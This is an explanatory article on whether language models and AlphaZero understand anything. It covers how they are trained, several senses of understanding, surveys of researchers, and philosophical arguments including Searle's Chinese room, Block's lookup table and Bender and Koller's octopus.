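# Do trained language models and game-playing systems understand anything?

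## The two kinds of system and what "understanding" can mean

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Self-play systems learn a board game by playing against copies of themselves. The best-known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. Both kinds of program now do better than most people at tasks that seem to call for thought. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether either kind understands what it is doing and whether any goals it pursues are its own. Experiments can settle some of the disagreement, but much of it comes from people using the word "understand" to mean different things.

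The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a machine. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She can't learn much from the model's average score on medical tests, because a model can score well by using superficial cues and her patient is unusual. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected.

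### How a language model is made

Language models and AlphaZero both use artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over millions or billions of examples, to improve a score called the training objective. The network itself need not have this objective as a goal.

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can think of as encoding what the token might mean. A mechanism called attention then mixes information from the surrounding text into each vector,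 layer by layer. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The network uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, where the correct answer is already in the text. It estimates P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each token given all those before it. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Nobody gives the network a grammar or the rules of chess. It learns them, to whatever extent it does, because doing so lowers the penalty. To write, the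 program chooses a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They show it requests paired with good answers. They also have people rank its answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. More recently, they have added problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known results or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out its working before answering these problems, and training reinforces the working that ended in a correct result. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter.

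Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common dismissal of language models as mere predictors of text. The dismissal ignores later training, which optimises for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point leaves open whether models understand anything, and one has to examine the trained model to find out.

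Language models are now often used as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls for and feeds the results back, in a loop that needs no human at each step. Tools can greatly improve performance. Lin cites a model with access to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claims that "the model" understands genomics therefore has to say whether they mean the network alone or the network with its databases.

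### How AlphaZero is made

Older chess programs relied on human experts, who wrote down what makes a position good (a safe king, sound pawns) and let the machine search through millions of positions. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, started by learning from human games instead. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that its designers trained it on about 30 million moves by strong players before they let it play itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

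Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how AlphaZero works in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and a single number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end. A tree search uses both to explore many possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. The search then uses how often it tried each first move to produce a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own because it comes from looking ahead.

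Training begins with random weights and, in effect, random play. The program plays both sides, picking moves by search, until the rules give a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the weights (θ) to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate of the outcome gets closer to the actual outcome. The second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The third only keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 5%, and the search finds that the move wins a rook and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training pushes the 5% up towards 60%. When a similar position comes up, the search starts with that move and can explore further beyond it. A better network therefore improves the search, which gives the network better move probabilities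 to learn from.

After four hours of this, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the world-champion chess program of 2016. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength must come from how the network selects which positions to examine.

The two kinds of system learn from different sources. A pretrained language model gets nearly everything from text that people wrote, including their concepts, explanations and mistakes. When it produces a sensible statement about chess, it may be repeating a chess writer, and an experimenter has to rule that out. AlphaZero learned only from the rules and the results of its games, so it cannot have copied anyone. But it cannot explain its moves in words, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate network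 for each game. Developers now also train language models on checkable results, which makes the difference smaller, although that training starts from a network already trained on human writing.

### Five senses of "understanding"

Suppose a language model is given a chess position in which White has a knight on d5, Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8, and no black piece guards c7. It is asked how White can win the rook. The answer is to move the knight to c7, where it attacks the king and the rook at once. Black has to save the king, so the knight can take the rook. Players call such a double attack a fork. If the model answers correctly, does it understand forks?

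On one reading, a model understands forks if it can use the idea correctly in new cases. Chen, Grimm and colleagues call such accounts of functional understanding "ability-based" in *Machine understanding* (2026). A single right answer is weak evidence, since the position may have been in the training text. A better test would move the pieces to other squares, try forks by pawns and queens, and include positions where the fork fails, for instance because a black queen on d8 can capture the knight. A model that got all of these right would understand forks in this sense, whatever went on inside it. Lin accepts that current language models have functional understanding within limited domains, but denies that they have the human kind.

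Others look for an internal model of the subject, meaning a set of states that stand for the pieces and their squares and that the network uses to find its answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*² and gets 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer the table, while someone who looks for an internal model will prefer the formula. The formula also gives answers for times that are not in the table.

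Real systems show the same split. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan. The model gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but Chen and colleagues note that the street map implicit in its predictions contained physically impossible layouts. For the fork, the matching questions are whether the network tracks the rook's position and whether its answer would change if someone altered that internal record.

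Grasping *why* something is so requires more. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example: a child hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire, and so knows the cause, but cannot explain how wiring starts fires. A language model could likewise repeat from a chess book that forks work because the opponent can save only one piece. One way to spell out "grasping", which Chen and colleagues adopt from the philosopher James Woodward, is as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, if the rook stood on b8, the knight on c7 would not attack it and the check would win nothing. If each player could make two moves in a row, Black could save both pieces, and most forks would no longer work. A model that could work out the answer about double moves without having read it would be doing more than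 repeating the textbook sentence.

Some philosophers hold that none of this amounts to understanding unless the symbols refer to things in the world, a connection known as grounding. Chen and colleagues describe a view on which a word refers through its causal history. The model's "strawberry" would be about strawberries because the people who wrote its training text had encountered them. Critics reply that reference requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. Chess is an easy case for grounding because its rules define nearly everything about a knight. AlphaZero may also be better grounded in chess than a language model is, because it takes in the game itself rather than people's talk about it.

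Finally, "understanding" can mean conscious comprehension, the experience a player has when they suddenly notice the fork. The model's answer would read the same whether or not the model had this experience. A model could also describe the experience convincingly, because it was trained on many people's descriptions of it.

In people these abilities tend to come together, so a teacher who hears a good explanation can assume the pupil will also solve the next problem. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. A model may give an excellent explanation of forks in chess and then blunder in the next position.

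### The dispute among researchers

Later writers often start from the account of the dispute in Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. One camp held that language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet at the human level. The other held that models trained to predict words had learned the form of language without its meaning, and that people who saw more in them were falling for the "Eliza effect", named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled its users.

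Mitchell and Krakauer were wary of test scores. They recall that BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of arguments, but researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away the right answer. With those cues removed, it did no better than guessing. They think human understanding rests on concepts, meaning compact mental models of cause and effect. They found that language models of GPT-3's generation lacked the abilities such concepts support, apart from "limited sparks". That finding may not apply to models trained since.

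Their questions have lasted better. They ask whether speaking of understanding in such systems is simply a category mistake. If it is not, do the systems form something like human concepts even without physical experience? If the systems do not form such concepts, could statistical correlations on a huge scale still produce equivalent abilities, or a new and nonhuman form of understanding? They mention AlphaZero, with its "alien" form of intuition for chess, as a possible example of nonhuman understanding, and they call for a science that can compare different modes of understanding.

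At about the same time, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked specialists in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. Overall agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or other kinds of data, and only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, the number who completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently written at least two papers in the field. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use their own preferred definition, so some of the disagreement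 may be about what the word means. The question was also about what could be built in principle, so agreeing did not imply any view about the models of 2022.

Newer polls have asked whether language models know things or are intelligent. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a poll in which 54% of philosophers denied that language models currently know things and 11% affirmed it. Among computer scientists, the figures were 31% and 34%. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, and 29% considered the systems of the time intelligent. Neither poll repeats the 2022 question, and both are too old to show what researchers think of today's models. The dispute continues, and Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the description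 of these systems as "stochastic parrots" an insult to people's intelligence.

### Which evidence bears on which sense

Behavioural tests give the most direct evidence of correct use in new cases. If understanding means having an internal model, a test score is only indirect evidence, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Questions about altered situations can give some evidence that a system grasps why something is so, provided the answers were not in the training text. Adversarial play, in which an opponent looks for positions that a program handles badly, is a severe test of the same kind. A clear failure shows that the program has not mastered the whole game, but it may still understand most of it.

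Achievements in real use, such as a proof of a previously unproved theorem, have one advantage over tests, because the finished answer cannot have been in the training text. They are strong evidence of correct use but weaker evidence about how the system reached the answer.

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has an internal model. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information, such as the position of the rook, from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change the activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

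Reference and consciousness are harder to test by experiment. Whether a model's words refer to anything depends on where its training data came from and on which theory of reference is right, and only the first is a matter of record. Chen and colleagues observe that no measure of consciousness is widely accepted. Work on both questions therefore relies more on philosophical arguments, such as John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Studies of the goals that models pursue address a separate question, since a system could understand chess very well and still not care about winning.

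## Arguments that running a program is not enough

John Searle, an American philosopher, devised the Chinese room thought experiment in response to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program would answer that he didn't, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

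### Searle's room

Searle imagines that he is locked alone in a room and can read English but not Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers. After he has practiced and the rules have been improved, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The people also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well.

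Searle knows what the English stories are about. He does not know the Chinese word for hamburger, and he cannot learn it from the rules. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (his French is better than his German), but he says the computer has none.

*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the numbered version that Searle published in 1984:

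1. Programs are purely formal: they handle symbols by their shape.
2. Human minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone neither amounts to content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor suffices for one.

The room supports the third premise, because Searle follows the rules perfectly and still does not learn what the symbols mean. He concludes only that having the right program is not enough for thinking. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial one could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding.

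Several critics attack the first premise, arguing that a program on a shelf is purely formal but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are formal, form is not enough to make something crumbly, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. To block the parody, Searle has to say that the physical machine contributes nothing relevant to meaning. He does say this, arguing that the same program could run on silicon, water pipes or a man with a rulebook.

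### Four replies and Searle's answers

Searle answered the main replies in the original paper. Philosophers have continued the exchanges ever since without reaching a consensus.

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It grants that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols does. The man is only one part of that system, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

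Searle's answer assumes that if anything in his head understood Chinese, he would too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole thinks that memorising the program would be more like having two persons in one head. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the response will not give Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle. Jack Copeland compares this to catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain solve equations that the catcher knows nothing about. Searle's failure to understand Chinese therefore does not show that nothing in his head understands it. These arguments do not show that something does understand, and Searle complains that the reply merely assumes it.

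In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and arms, so it can see and handle hamburgers. Supporters think that words get their meaning partly from this kind of grounding. Searle notes that adding something to the program already concedes his main point. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but to him they are just more symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a word, and that we can't draw conclusions about other links from this one. Many philosophers have some sympathy for the robot reply. Those who accept it agree with Searle that a program on its own doesn't understand, but they think one with the right connections to the world would, although nobody has settled what those connections are.

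Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and ask how the brain could understand Chinese if the program does not. In response, Searle replaces the rulebook with water pipes that have one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves until Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

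This answer is weaker than Searle's others because it rests on a hunch that plumbing cannot understand, rather than on what the man knows about himself. A brain seen up close looks no more capable of understanding. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's neurons, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs as the cells they replace. The person goes on talking as before. If the chips preserve only the pattern of firing, Searle has to say that at some stage the person's words stop meaning anything, even though no listener could tell.

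According to the other-minds reply, we judge from other people's behaviour that they understand, so we should judge the same of a computer that behaves as well. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people, not how he knows they have it. He uses the Chinese room to argue that it cannot be just a program and its output, since those can exist without understanding. He is right that evidence of understanding differs from understanding itself, but he still has to explain why the same evidence should count for people and not for machines. When he discusses animals, he offers the reason that we credit dogs with thoughts partly because their bodies resemble ours. That would make it hard to judge whether visitors from another planet who spoke fluent Chinese understood it.

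The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a system without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding itself. Searle's defenders could reply that understanding is just how brains came to produce the behaviour.

### Block's machine that looks up its answers

A year after Searle's paper, Ned Block attacked a different claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever someone says. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason. His example was a machine that gives sensible replies throughout an hour-long typed conversation by looking up each one.

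Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write them as an imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence of that conversation. When the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine always says something sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

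Nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If any of these can come at each step, the number of conversations that are *n* sentences long is

(10¹⁵)ⁿ = 10¹⁵ⁿ

Each extra sentence multiplies the size of the table by 10¹⁵. Two sentences give 10³⁰ possible conversations, and six give 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour's conversation of about 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The programmers can save space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the questioner might say. Then only the questioner's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

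A table that covered only the questioner's opening sentence would need 10¹⁵ replies, a thousand for every weight in a language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights. Covering the second sentence as well would take 10³⁰. A model that replies sensibly across anything like this range must work out its replies, using procedures that apply to many different inputs. It may still have memorised particular passages, and the procedures may be crude. Block himself suggests that a small table combined with tricks like Eliza's might be enough to match most people, who get bored and lose track in long conversations.

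*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Searle's rulebook. A Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions about any numbers, so a finite rulebook that matches a Chinese speaker must contain methods of calculation. For example, there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to twenty digits, but a page of instructions for long multiplication covers them all. Searle allowed the rulebook to contain any program, so this does not refute him, but it corrects the common picture of the man looking up replies in a phrasebook.

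The table machine is impossible in practice, but it still works as a counterexample because Block's opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition fails if something could conceivably meet it without being intelligent. Block also gives a more ordinary case, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. Anyone watching only one board would think Jones was a genius. His moves are as good as a grandmaster's, but we can judge his own grasp of chess only by learning how he produces them.

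Behaviour alone therefore does not settle whether a system understands, because the internal process matters too. Block does not require that process to be like ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that imagined Martians are intelligent because their minds work quite differently from human minds. The table machine fails because its processing is too simple, and it would still fail if the table had come into existence by accident, without programmers. Block admits that he cannot say what kind of "richness" a process needs.

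### Original and derived intentionality

Searle uses intentionality, the property of being about something, to explain why computers seem to understand. A printed sentence about a rook is about a rook only because people read it that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. A player's belief that the rook is on a8 has original intentionality, because it seems to be about the rook without anyone having to interpret it. Searle holds that computers have only the derived kind. In his view, a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four, and its programmers and users supply the meaning. Similarly, people extend their own purposes to their tools, which is why they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

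The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours. On his view, attributing a belief to someone is a way of predicting what they will do, not a description of an intrinsic property. If we can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it believes its queen is under attack, then it has intentionality in the only sense there is. Dennett also thinks that Searle confuses having meaning with being conscious of meaning.

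The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle's best objection to views like this is that a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers, and if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere. One can answer that attributing beliefs to a thermostat doesn't help us predict what it will do, whereas we could hardly predict people without attributing beliefs to them. That makes the difference between people and thermostats one of degree, which Searle would not accept.

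Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not really add, because people do the adding and use the machines to help. But he thought that states can acquire genuine content through their history, by natural selection or by learning. On his view, a perfect copy of a person assembled by a lightning strike in a swamp would have no beliefs, because it would lack that history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account seems to leave room for artificial systems that acquire the right history by learning. Training a network may not count as the right kind of learning, but on Dretske's view a trained network is at least a better candidate for genuine content than an adding machine.

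### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle's 1980 conclusion was about understanding, but thirty years later he described the Chinese room as showing that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this change. Searle links intentionality to consciousness by holding that a state with original intentionality must at least potentially be conscious. If so, a system that could never be conscious could never mean anything by its words. The Chinese room argument relies on the same link, since our evidence that the man in the room does not understand Chinese is that he is not aware of understanding it. Larry Hauser objects that a person may understand something even when it seems to him that he doesn't.

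Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for meaning. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs have meaning only for Egyptologists. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its words, because it would also need commitments that could be true or false by its own standards and the ability to recognise its mistakes.

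The hieroglyph case shows that consciousness is not sufficient for understanding, but so does Searle's man, who is also conscious. The case leaves open whether consciousness is necessary, so Searle could accept all of it. Krzanowski's further claim that present language models lack such commitments is less well supported. His main support is that they optimise probabilities rather than truth, but this describes only their training objective. A model might come to track what is true because doing so improves its score, most directly when it trains on problems with checkable answers.

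Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. He relies on a distinction from Block's later work between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Where thinking and understanding do depend on consciousness, Masley argues, they depend on aspects of access consciousness that current models can replicate. He does not claim that the models have experiences. He blames the view that understanding requires consciousness on a picture of the mind as an inner theatre, in which nobody can think or understand unless a small observer is watching. He compares "understand" to "lift", which people apply to forklifts without supposing that forklifts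 have minds.

The comparison with forklifts does not prove much by itself. Everyone agrees that lifting is just a matter of what gets done, but Searle denies this of understanding. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Masley better support. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but you consciously experience hearing a question about 10 and 14. If you went on to answer every such question correctly, a teacher would say that you understood sums, whatever you experienced. The example shows that we can pick out a useful kind of understanding that does not depend on experience. It does not rule out other kinds, and some philosophers, such as Terry Horgan, insist that genuine meaning requires states with a felt character of their own.

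*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses a lookup table like Block's to argue that language models are not conscious. A sufficiently wide network with a single hidden layer can imitate the replies of a model with fixed weights as closely as one likes, and such a table can give the same replies as that network. The table is not conscious. If a theory implies that the model is conscious, it must either imply the same of the table, which makes the theory trivial, or treat the two differently although they behave alike, which the paper counts as refuting the theory. Someone persuaded by Block will see nothing wrong with treating them differently. The model and the table reach the same replies by different processes, and a theory about internal processes should distinguish them.

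### Does the argument change for a learned network?

Searle meant his argument to cover any program, and a trained network runs as a program. The man in the room could do its arithmetic by hand. If a network has a trillion weights and uses each of them once per token, he would have to do about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. At one a second, each token would take him more than 60,000 years, and he would still not have learned any Chinese. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) compares the room, which follows explicit rules, with a network, which follows learned weights, and concludes that both manipulate symbols without understanding. The comparison is fair in that both processes are formal, but the conclusion about understanding is open to the same replies as Searle's.

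A man working through a network by hand is so slow that the example may distort our intuitions about understanding. Paul and Patricia Churchland, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, illustrate this by imagining someone waving a magnet in a dark room. The hand moves far too slowly to produce visible light, so the darkness does not refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Dennett goes further and claims that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

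Trained systems differ from Schank's program in where their knowledge comes from. Schank's group built the restaurant script by hand, so it was natural to say that any understanding belonged to them. Nobody at an AI company writes a definition of a hamburger into a language model. One could credit the people who wrote its training text, but AlphaZero did not learn from human games. Block distinguishes his table, which can only repeat what its programmers thought of, from a machine that they equip with general ways of learning and solving problems. He says the second machine's intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did much to produce it. By that standard, AlphaZero's skill at chess belongs to AlphaZero. A language model is a mixed case, since some of its replies repeat its sources and others do not.

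Searle could reply that the man can follow the rules without understanding, whoever or whatever produced them. Chess makes this reply harder to assess. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could run on paper without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. If the man in the room ran AlphaZero by hand, he would play chess very well without knowing that he was playing it. Unlike a simulated rainstorm, which makes nobody wet, a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts of a system are organised.

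Functional understanding is like chess, in that a program that simulates it well enough has it. A system that performs well enough in new cases therefore has functional understanding, and Searle's argument does not count against this. The dispute is over whether there is a further kind of understanding that, like rain, a program can simulate without producing. Andy Clark believed that thought depends on flexible, fine-grained structure that Schank's programs lacked, so he thought Searle was right about those programs but wrong about neural networks. If Clark is right, researchers have to examine what a network has learned, whereas if Searle is right, no pattern of computation they find there could be enough.

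## Arguments about learning meaning from text alone

Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. A narrower group of arguments applies only to systems that learned language from text alone. Critics who make these arguments can accept that some other machine might understand. They say text lacks something a learner needs, so even a perfect learner with unlimited text would never find out what the words mean. If they are right, other kinds of training might help, such as learning from pictures or by acting in the world.

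### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, which Harnad compares to a merry-go-round because you never arrive at what anything means. The task is very hard but perhaps possible if you already speak another language. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible if Chinese is to be your first language, and he says that a computer with nothing but symbols is in this position.

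Harnad agreed with Searle that the symbols in such a computer have meaning only for the people who interpret them, but he thought engineers could solve the problem by tying some words to the senses. To use the word "horse", a system would need internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, so that it could tell one horse from another. It would also need a learned detector for the features that horses share and other animals lack, so that it could name them. It could then learn other words by description. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" by reading that a zebra is a striped horse.

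Harnad criticised programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the detectors. A language model is a neural network, but if its only input is text, its vectors stand for words and are connected only to other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore argue that replacing symbols with vectors makes no difference by itself. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still relies on Harnad's argument to explain why text is ungrounded.

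However, a dictionary is a poor stand-in for a model's training text. It contains only definitions, but the training text contains trillions of words that people wrote while giving directions, reporting experiments and arguing about what happened. A decipherer could work out far more from this text than from a dictionary.

### The octopus case

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out to show that the amount of text makes no difference. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

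*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. *M* contains the pair (*e*, *i*) if someone can use *e* to convey *i*. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system is given expressions without the intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn which intents go with which expressions.

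In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. He eventually learns to predict how B will answer A, and he notices that certain words occur in similar contexts. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

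O manages small talk because his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O can't build one because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A is happy with the answer only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what she means. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception if she survived the attack. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

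The experiment makes a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction has fared badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They changed the story so that A never notices the octopus. Bender and Koller had argued that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also learn general procedures, like those Searle's rulebook would have to contain.

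The claim about meaning depends on whether one can learn about things that are absent from one's data, not on whether A notices. People sometimes can. Astronomers, for example, have learned what distant stars are made of from their light alone. Text is likewise an effect of the world and of what people want, and Bender and Koller agree that the patterns O learned reflect A's and B's intents. They would answer that astronomers begin with substances they have studied on Earth, while O begins with nothing. Harnad draws the same distinction between learning a second language and learning a first.

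Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from recordings. To learn a language, children seem to need someone who attends to the same things they do. But a system trained on many thousands of times more words than a child hears might learn differently.

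### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. They also argued that a model's text seems coherent because readers supply the meaning, as A does with O's messages.

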